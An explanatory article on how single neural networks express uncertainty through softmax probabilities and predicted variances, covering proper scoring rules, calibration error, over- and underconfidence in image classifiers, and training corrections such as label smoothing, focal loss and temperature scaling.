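# Single neural networks that predict their own uncertainty: softmax probabilities, predicted variances and their limits

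## How does a single network express uncertainty?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the outputs match known answers as closely as possible. In most applications the weights then stay fixed, and the network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong, or how far off it may be, so that a hospital or a car manufacturer can set doubtful predictions aside or pass them to a person.

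A network with fixed weights can express uncertainty by outputting a probability distribution over the possible answers instead of a single answer. This distribution is wide for some inputs and narrow for others. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) uses the name "single deterministic methods" for all approaches that get their uncertainty from one forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the layers. It distinguishes them from Bayesian networks, whose weights are random quantities, from combinations of several networks, and from methods that run one network on several altered copies of the same input. Some single deterministic methods add an extra component to a trained network, but the two most familiar ones don't need one because the uncertainty is part of the network's ordinary output.

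### Probabilities for classes, a spread for quantities

In classification the network has to pick one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a network gives three classes logits of 4, 2 and 0, softmax takes their exponentials, 54.6, 7.39 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 62.99, to get probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Logits of 104, 102 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities must also add up to one over the listed classes, so none can go to "none of these" unless the designer adds it as a class.

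*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes two summaries of the softmax output that serve as uncertainty scores. Confidence is the largest probability, which is 0.867 in the example. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out the distribution is, and in the example it is 0.44. With three classes, it ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when the classes share it equally. Distributions with the same confidence can have different entropies. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have a confidence of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95.

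Regression predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. A standard regression network outputs one number, with no measure of how reliable it is. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used a network whose final layer outputs a mean and a variance, and treated each observed value as a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and variance. Suppose the network predicts a mean of 18 degrees and a variance of 4 for tomorrow. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 2 degrees, so if the Gaussian is right, the temperature will fall between 16 and 20 degrees on about 68% of days with this prediction.

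*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) derives both entropy and variance from one rule, taken from older work in decision theory: find the best action under a given set of beliefs, and measure uncertainty by the loss still expected from that action. If the action is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. If the action is to state a whole distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the best choice is to state one's actual beliefs and the expected loss is their entropy. If the action is to choose a label and the loss is one for each wrong label, the expected loss is one minus the confidence. These expected losses are all calculated from the predictor's own beliefs. The calculation doesn't guarantee that those beliefs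 match the world, so any such guarantee has to come from training.

### Why training yields probabilities at all

Training data seldom contain probabilities. A photograph is labelled "cat", for example, rather than "70% cat". A network can still learn meaningful probabilities from such labels because of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.14 if the first class is correct, 2.14 if the second is, and 4.14 if the third is.

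If 1,000 patients have identical medical records, the network receives the same input for all of them and has to give them all the same probability of infection, q. If 700 of them have an infection, its average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7, where the derivative −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q) is zero. The network therefore minimizes its loss by outputting the true frequency of infection, even though every label is only yes or no.

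The example generalises. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) splits the expected loss into two terms:

expected loss = entropy of the true distribution + divergence between the true and the predicted distribution

The network cannot change the first term. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the prediction and the true probabilities, and is zero only when they are equal. For the patients, the first term sets a minimum expected loss of 0.61, and a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.15. Statisticians call a loss a strictly proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest only when the prediction matches the true probabilities. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology, where Brier wanted a penalty that forecasters could not reduce by misstating their beliefs. Brier's own rule, the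 squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is also strictly proper.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, proved that both squared error and cross-entropy reach their minimum when a network's outputs equal the true class probabilities given the input. By their account, many users at the time thought that any output away from zero or one meant the network needed more training. Richard and Lippmann also trained small networks on artificial problems with a single input and known probabilities. The outputs followed the known values closely and added up to one without being constrained to. The estimates got worse with less training data or a smaller network.

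The theorem is sound, but real training only approaches the ideal it describes, and can fall short in several separate ways.

The most obvious limit is the amount of data. No hospital has 1,000 patients with identical records, and hardly any photograph occurs twice in a training set. The network therefore has to infer frequencies from similar inputs, which it can do badly when it has few examples. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes an alternative loss for small data sets, describes the guarantee of ordinary cross-entropy as "far from being reached" on such data sets.

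The network also has to be flexible enough to represent the true distribution of outcomes. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give a simple counterexample with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network without hidden layers. Inputs of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs of the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, and the best such curve misstates the frequencies badly, even though it minimises a proper loss over all the curves available. Similarly, a regression network that outputs a mean and a variance can describe only bell-shaped distributions, so no choice of mean and variance is correct if the true outcomes cluster around two separate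 values.

A flexible network still needs an optimiser that finds the right weights. Rojas (1996), in *A Short Proof of the Posterior Probability Property of Classifier Neural Networks*, stressed that the result assumes a perfectly trained network, whereas practical training stops at an approximate local minimum. The classes must also be as common in the training data as in the population where the network is used. A network trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients will overstate the risk in a population where one person in a hundred is sick, although Richard and Lippmann note that a user who knows both rates can correct for this.

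As Waghmare and Ziegel state the theorem, it guarantees only that the prediction that minimises the loss equals the true distribution for almost every input that the data distribution produces. It doesn't cover other inputs. The loss doesn't depend on a network's outputs there, so two networks with the same perfect score on familiar inputs can give opposite answers on unfamiliar ones.

### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

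A probability of one half can express two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares predicting whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may put the chance at 50% both times, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. The coin toss is an example of data uncertainty, also called aleatoric, which remains however much one learns because the input does not determine the outcome. The word is an example of model uncertainty, also called epistemic, which comes from too little data or the wrong model and which more information could reduce.

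In neural networks, data uncertainty typically comes from blurred images, noisy sensors, careless labels and measurements that omit important information. Pearce and colleagues give an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Even the best network should be undecided about a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7. The same network should also be undecided about a picture of a shirt, in this case because it learned nothing about shirts in training. The shirt is an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that was absent from the training data. Gawlikowski and colleagues distinguish such inputs from milder shifts, such as a blurred picture of a dog shown to a network that classifies cats and dogs. A bird would be out-of-distribution for that network because it belongs to neither class.

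They also list five sources of uncertainty in a prediction: changes in the world since the data were collected, noise in the measurements, the structure of the network, chance effects in its training, and inputs from an unknown domain. They count only measurement noise as data uncertainty and the other four as model uncertainty. They state that the softmax output "cannot be associated with model uncertainty", and they regard it and the predicted standard deviation as the usual representations of data uncertainty. If they are right, these outputs cover only one of the five sources.

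Some researchers want a third category, distributional uncertainty, for doubt that arises because an input comes from a region the training data did not cover, as distinct from doubt about the weights. Both the survey and *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) discuss it. Others think the original division is confused, and their objection to the word "reducible" is reasonable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman noted that two overlapping classes may separate cleanly once someone measures a second feature, which would remove the supposedly irreducible uncertainty. The same objection applies to the coin toss. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance, so whether the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the model chosen for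 the analysis.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example of ignorance that more data of the same kind cannot reduce. All the training examples come from one location, where the labels are fair coin flips. The model must predict labels at a second location, where every label equals a hidden bit, either 0 or 1. A million more examples from the first location would reveal nothing about the bit, but a single example from the second would reveal it completely. Young therefore splits model uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove.

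Definitions of model uncertainty can conflict even on a toy problem. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses, that the answer is always yes or that it is always no. Model uncertainty is maximal if measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree but close to zero if measured by how many remain, and both measures have serious defenders.

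These disagreements are mostly about definitions, and the contrast between the coin and the Swahili word remains useful as long as one says what further information could be obtained. Whether a network can separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice is a harder question.

### What it means for a probability to be right

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

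Perfectly calibrated predictions can still fail to tell cases apart. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day. In the counterexample from Błasiok and colleagues, a constant prediction of one half would also be perfectly calibrated, but logistic regression fits a sloping curve instead because it achieves a lower loss. A proper loss depends both on how well predictions tell cases apart and on how well they match the observed frequencies, so minimizing it with a restricted model may worsen one to improve the other.

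Calibration is separate from accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues emphasise. A network that is right 95% of the time is miscalibrated if it states 99.9% confidence, while one that is right only 60% of the time is calibrated if it states 60%.

Confidence scores can rank right answers above wrong ones perfectly and still be poor probabilities. Suppose a classifier gets half its answers right, with a confidence of 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong. A threshold of 0.985 catches every error, even though the classifier's confidence is far higher than its 50% accuracy. Tests on out-of-distribution inputs usually measure only ranking, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one (50% for guessing). A good AUROC is therefore not evidence that the probabilities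 are accurate.

Calibration is also a property of groups. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, but a guarantee about all patients with the same score may hide large differences between them.

### One network or several

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and how much the outputs differ is a measure of model uncertainty.

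The drawback of ensembles is that they need more computation and memory. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default, which means five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five forward passes for every prediction. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) reports that, when labelling every pixel of an image, a single softmax network took about 275 milliseconds and an ensemble of three took 876, with nearly the same accuracy. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, say these demands hinder the use of ensembles in real-life and mobile applications. A single network needs one training run, and one forward pass gives both the prediction and its uncertainty. Gawlikowski and colleagues rate its computation and memory needs as low throughout, but they rate its sensitivity to the starting weights and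 training settings as high, since there is no second network to compare it with.

A single output distribution doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. It has to represent noise in the measurements, gaps in the data, a badly chosen model and inputs the network was never meant to handle. Mukhoti and colleagues found that ambiguous handwritten digits received a high softmax entropy, as they should, but that the entropy of out-of-distribution inputs was arbitrary. Networks trained on the same data could give the same unfamiliar input a low value, a high one or anything in between. Even perfect training would not separate the sources of uncertainty. A learner that gives equal weight to "always yes" and "always no" has to output a probability of 0.5, as it would for a fair coin, and the negative log-likelihood depends only on that probability. Yet one more observation would remove the uncertainty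 in the first case but not in the second.

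## Why do softmax probabilities misstate how often a classifier is right?

A classifier that reached the minimum of its expected loss would be perfectly calibrated, but real classifiers' confidence is often well above or below their accuracy, even on new inputs of the same kind as the training data. Studies from the late 2010s mostly found overconfidence, but several newer networks are underconfident.

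### Measuring the gap

A single prediction can't show whether a confidence of 0.8 was justified, because the answer is simply right or wrong. The expected calibration error therefore compares averages. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sorted a network's predictions on labelled test examples into bins of equal width, such as all those with a confidence between 0.9 and 1, and calculated

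ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc(Bₘ) is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is the bin's mean confidence.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are right. Its accuracy is 0.85, so the gap is 0.10. The second bin has 40 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.65, and 26 of them are right, so its accuracy is also 0.65 and the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

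A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points of a perfectly calibrated network lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident one lie below it. In the example, one point is on the diagonal and the other is 0.10 below it. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.10 in the example).

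### How training pushes confidence too high

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer image classifier from the 1990s, with a much newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. The result surprised them because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems.

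They then varied one feature of the networks at a time. Adding layers to a ResNet, or filters to each layer, tended to reduce the classification error but substantially increased the ECE. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values passing between layers to make training easier, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but worsened its calibration. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, and the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet kept falling well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Engineers had been moving towards deeper and wider networks with batch normalisation and little weight decay, so each of these trends made overconfidence more likely. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that these features cause miscalibration, but they propose a mechanism.

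The true probabilities give the lowest average cross-entropy over the population, but other probabilities can give a lower loss on a training set. For the 1,000 patients with identical records, the average loss cannot fall below 0.61. If each record also contains a patient number, a large enough network can memorise every outcome and bring its training loss close to zero by giving probabilities near 0 or 1. This doesn't help it predict the next patient's outcome. A network can memorise photographs in the same way, since hardly any two are identical.

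Early in training, the network reduces its loss mainly by getting more training images right. Once it classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident, most simply by scaling up all the logits. Doubling the earlier example's logits of 4, 2 and 0 leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises its probability from 0.867 to 0.982 and, if that class is correct, reduces the loss from 0.14 to 0.02.

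The effect on new images is different because the network still gets some of them wrong. Suppose new images with these logits belong to the first class 75% of the time and the second class 25% of the time. Doubling the logits leaves the error rate at 25% but increases the average loss from 0.64 to 1.02, because the loss on each wrong answer rises from 2.14 to 4.02. The training loss doesn't show this increase because the network gets hardly any training images wrong by that stage.

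Guo and colleagues observed this divergence while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the data, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a tenth. The error and the loss on test images both fell immediately. The test loss then rose for the rest of training as the network overfitted the likelihood, but the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. A developer who chose the weights with the lowest test loss would have got better probabilities but lost about two percentage points of accuracy, and developers who compete on accuracy have little reason to do that.

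### Newer networks can err in the other direction

The earlier result still holds for older kinds of network. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (*Socrates Loss*, 2026) trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy and measured 77.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.102. VGG-16, another convolutional network (one that applies small filters across the whole image), had an ECE of 0.132.

Large networks with extensive pretraining, meaning training on a big general dataset before the task of interest, can be better calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The most accurate families included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses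 convolutions. Both were well calibrated compared with older networks, including those that Guo and colleagues had tested.

Parts of the earlier pattern still held within families. Larger versions of a design usually had a somewhat higher ECE and a lower classification error, and longer pretraining made networks more accurate but worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. After a correction for average overconfidence, one ResNet-based network had an ECE of about 0.018 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Because neither size nor data explained the differences between families, Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause.

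Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the improvement had not continued. They tested six published networks on ImageNet, and the three newest, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were systematically underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence suggested. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older ViT was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt's ECE is nearly as large as that of the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, but the ResNet was overconfident. Hekler and colleagues note that underconfidence is the safer error when a wrong answer has serious consequences, although it also sends more cases than necessary to a human reviewer.

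They did not test what causes the underconfidence. Architecture alone is an unlikely explanation, because ConvNeXt is convolutional while BEiT and EVA are transformers. Large-scale pretraining alone doesn't explain it either, since the better-calibrated ViT was also pretrained at large scale. Hekler and colleagues mention several other candidates, including data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety. One form of augmentation, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and blends their labels to match, so a label may be 60% cat and 40% dog. According to *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025), strong blending tends to make networks underconfident and may increase their ECE. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues found that changing only the loss function could also make an overconfident network underconfident.

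CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, and whether it appears overconfident or underconfident depends on a single scaling factor. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), however, describes the probabilities from the raw similarity scores of CLIP and a similar network, SigLIP, as nearly uniform and therefore underconfident. The two findings are probably compatible. Cosine similarity, the usual measure for such comparisons, lies between −1 and 1. If softmax received these values directly, the highest possible confidence among 1,000 classes would be 0.007. The scores become usable probabilities only after they are multiplied by the scaling factor, a number larger than 1.

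Results on ImageNet also transfer poorly to specialised images. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of their architectures to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks, although ConvNeXt had been one of the worst-calibrated networks on ImageNet. Recent large models can be overconfident too. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found overconfidence in every vision-language model it tested on medical questions, and larger models did no better. A developer therefore can't infer the size or direction of the error from a network's age or accuracy, and has to measure it on data from the intended use.

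### What the expected calibration error hides

One weakness of the ECE is that it depends on the number of bins, and Minderer and colleagues describe two opposite biases that result. Wide bins hide errors. If half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.7 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the measured gap is zero. Separate, narrower bins for the two groups would each show a gap of 0.2.

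Narrow bins create the opposite problem, because they contain few predictions and their accuracy varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated network always has a confidence of 0.8, the share of right answers in a bin of five predictions will differ from 0.8 by 0.13 on average, compared with about 0.014 in a bin of 500. Chance variation is also larger when accuracy is close to 50% than when it is close to 100%, so using many bins inflates the ECE of less accurate networks more.

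This bias can reverse a conclusion. In one group of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate networks had a higher ECE with one number of bins and a lower ECE with another. For most of their results, they used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Hekler and colleagues used 15 bins, so small differences between the two studies' ECE values mean little.

The ECE also measures calibration only for the predicted class. Suppose a network gives a group of scans probabilities of 0.7 for a harmless lump, 0.2 for an infection and 0.1 for a tumour, and the true frequencies are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The ECE is zero because the top class has the right probability, yet tumours are twice as common as predicted. Full calibration is stricter because it requires every class to occur as often as predicted among all inputs with the same list of probabilities. This is hard to check when there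 are many classes, because few inputs share the same list. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues report an intermediate measure that averages the calibration errors of the individual classes.

Collecting more predictions doesn't fix a third weakness. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, point out that overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. For example, a network might state a confidence of 0.8 for two equally common kinds of image, but be right about the first kind every time and about the second 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is zero. Narrower bins don't help, because the stated confidence is the same for both kinds. A doctor who relied on the 0.8 would check the first kind too often and the second too rarely.

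A proper loss does distinguish this network from a better one. When scoring only whether the answer is right, a constant 0.8 has an expected negative log-likelihood of 0.50, while stating 1.0 and 0.6 for the two kinds would lower it to 0.34. This is one reason several recent studies report the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score alongside the ECE or instead of it, although both scores depend on more than calibration.

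Errors can also come from the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard calibration methods assume each example has one correct label. If 60% of people see a cat in each of a set of blurred photographs, and the data set labels them all "cat" by majority, a network that answers "cat" with a confidence of 1.0 has an ECE of zero, even though 40% of people would disagree.

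Even an accurate ECE is not enough to choose between two networks. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, in a setting where a user can pass doubtful images to an expert at a fixed cost. The more accurate network had the lower total cost as long as the user passed on no more than about 70% of the images. They found the same in the other model families they tested, though they caution that real costs can be more complicated.

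### Corrections during training

If overconfidence arises because the training loss keeps falling as the logits grow, a natural remedy is label smoothing, which changes the labels so that the loss stops falling. It takes a small share of the probability from the labelled class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and a share of 0.1, the target becomes 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the labelled class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91 ≈ 4.5, and a wider gap increases it.

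Label smoothing has a disadvantage, which Horowitz and Gal note: its loss is no longer a proper scoring rule. A network that minimised it perfectly would turn every true probability p into 0.9p + 0.01, so it would state 0.64 for an event with a true probability of 0.7, and 0.91 for an event that was certain. Label smoothing thus offsets the overconfidence from overfitting with deliberate underconfidence, and the network is well calibrated only if the two are about equal. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* adds that label smoothing takes the same share of probability from every label, whether or not annotators agreed about the image.

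Focal loss leaves the labels alone and multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

Here p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class, and γ is a number the developer chooses. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.81 at p = 0.1, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.9. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues explain that under cross-entropy, easy examples keep pushing the logits up even when confidence is already high, and that the factor in focal loss makes this push very small. Focal loss is not proper either. For the patients with a true infection rate of 0.7, the loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a stated probability of about 0.58.

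Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues tested focal loss, the Brier score as a training loss, and a new method, Socrates loss, which combines the focal factor with an extra output class for "unknown". Socrates loss also adds a penalty whenever a wrong class gets a higher probability than "unknown", and it blends the labels with the network's earlier predictions to steady training. The table gives their averages over five training runs on CIFAR-100.

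| Training loss | ResNet-110: accuracy | ResNet-110: ECE | VGG-16: accuracy | VGG-16: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.8% | 0.102 | 72.1% | 0.132 |
| Focal loss | 76.6% | 0.065 | 71.9% | 0.075 |
| Brier score | 74.3% | 0.043 | 53.9% | 0.065 |
| Socrates loss | 77.4% | 0.029 | 71.3% | 0.035 |

All three alternatives reduced the ECE but also lowered accuracy. The Brier score, although it is a proper scoring rule, lowered VGG-16's accuracy by 18 points. Focal loss made the ResNet underconfident, so part of its remaining ECE comes from overcorrection. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, focal loss averaged only 66% accuracy, against 97% for cross-entropy, and its accuracy varied greatly between runs.

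Socrates loss had the best balance on CIFAR-100, but its ECE on SVHN was higher than that of cross-entropy (0.025 against 0.016). Its advantage on CIFAR-100 also disappears when compared with temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by one fitted number. This lowered the ECE of the cross-entropy networks to 0.029 and 0.030.

In *Calibration in One Go*, Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss and change only the learning rate, making it smaller for the final layer than for the rest of the network. The final layer converts the features computed by the earlier layers into logits. They reason that, with a smaller learning rate, it can act as a calibrator to which the other layers adapt. The method needs no additional data or weights, but it is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

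With a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the slower final layer raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5% and reduced the negative log-likelihood from 2.98 to 1.08. Label smoothing reduced the negative log-likelihood to 1.58 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.8%. These gains may partly reflect a weak starting point, since a 50-layer ResNet that Horowitz and Gal trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 had a negative log-likelihood of 0.88. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the slower final layer reduced accuracy from 90.5% to 89.9%. Temperature scaling reached the same negative log-likelihood as the slower final layer there, 0.38, without reducing accuracy.

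Methods that improve a classifier's probabilities can make its confidence worse at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Kalampalikis and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated familiar images from out-of-distribution ones. Label smoothing reduced the AUROC from 94.8% to 80.6% for the network trained on SVHN and from 84.0% to 72.2% for CIFAR-10, but increased it from 71.9% to 74.4% for CIFAR-100. The slower final layer instead increased the original AUROC to 96.6% for SVHN and 87.0% for CIFAR-10, but reduced it to 68.5% for CIFAR-100. Developers who want to use confidence to filter out unfamiliar inputs therefore have to test that use separately.

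Horowitz and Gal train the classifier to give similar examples similar probabilities. Partway through training, they find the ten nearest neighbours of each training example, using the features the network has computed, and add a penalty to the cross-entropy for differences between neighbours' predicted probabilities. If two similar images have nearly the same chance of being classified correctly, a large difference in confidence between them is mostly error, and bringing the predictions closer together removes some of it. The penalty cannot remove errors that neighbours share, such as general overconfidence.

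The results fit this reasoning. Without correction after training, the method was weaker on ECE than on other measures, but its negative log-likelihood was lower than that of plain cross-entropy on all eleven benchmarks, and its accuracy was higher on nine. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, negative log-likelihood fell from 0.88 to 0.80. The gains were much smaller on text and tabular data, at most 1.3%. The method added less than 1% to training time on the CIFAR datasets.

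Horowitz and Gal applied temperature scaling to networks from all eight training methods they compared, including label smoothing and focal loss. On the CIFAR datasets, the ECE ranged from 0.022 to 0.063 before scaling and from 0.005 to 0.011 after. Fitting a single number after training therefore gave much of the benefit of losses that simply lower confidence. After scaling, the neighbour penalty still had a lower negative log-likelihood than cross-entropy on all eleven benchmarks. It also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones in all five image tests, which temperature scaling is not designed to do.

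## How does a network learn to predict a variance, and why does training go wrong?

The training data for a regression network contain the value observed for each input, but no label for how much that value might have varied. Weather records, for example, give the temperature on a particular day but not the range of temperatures that could have occurred. Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of the Target Probability Distribution*, proposed a way for a network to learn this spread without labels for it. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, believe Nix and Weigend were the first to model both a mean and a standard deviation with neural networks. The 1994 method is still the standard one, but training often goes wrong. The predicted variances may shrink to almost zero, or the network may stop improving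 on difficult inputs and predict a large variance for them instead.

### One loss for two outputs

For each input, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed value y under a Gaussian with that mean and variance. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect training, it is

loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term divides the squared error by the variance, so predicting a larger variance reduces the penalty for an error. The first term increases with the variance, so it penalizes large variances. If the variance were the same constant for every input, minimizing the loss would mean minimizing the squared error, as in ordinary regression.

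Suppose a temperature forecast is wrong by 2 degrees. The loss is 2.00 with a predicted variance of 1, 1.19 with a variance of 4 and 1.51 with a variance of 16. For a fixed residual r = y − μ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is (σ² − r²) / (2σ⁴), so the loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared residual, which is 4 in this example.

A network usually can't fit a separate variance to every example, because similar inputs produce similar outputs. If it can't distinguish four days, and its residuals on them are 1, −1, 3 and −3 degrees, the best shared variance is the average of the squared residuals, which is 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees. The network therefore learns the typical size of its errors from the same labels that train the mean.

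Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that this variance absorbs all of the remaining error, which then counts as data uncertainty. The loss does not distinguish noise in the temperatures from a mean that fits them badly.

A variance must be positive, but the last layer of a network can produce any number. Many networks therefore output the logarithm of the variance, s = ln σ², and recover the variance as exp(s), which is always positive. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) does this for light spectra from fusion plasmas, where the noise differs from one part of the spectrum to another. Statisticians call noise that varies with the input "heteroscedastic". The paper's network produces the mean and the log-variance from two small output layers, or heads, which share four hidden layers. Other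 designs use a separate network for each quantity.

### When the variance collapses to zero

If the best variance is the squared residual, the best variance for a residual of zero is zero. The loss is then ½ ln σ², which has no minimum. It falls from −2.3 at a standard deviation of 0.1 to −6.9 at 0.001 and −13.8 at 0.000001. Cross-entropy can't fall below zero because no class can have a probability above one, but a Gaussian density can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough interval.

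Large networks can fit every training point exactly, including the noise, because they have enough weights. Jordahn and colleagues show that once the residuals vanish, gradient descent always lowers the predicted variance, and the gradient grows as the variance shrinks. The network still makes errors on new inputs, and a small predicted variance makes the loss from those errors large. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.001, an error of 0.1 gives a loss of about 4,993.

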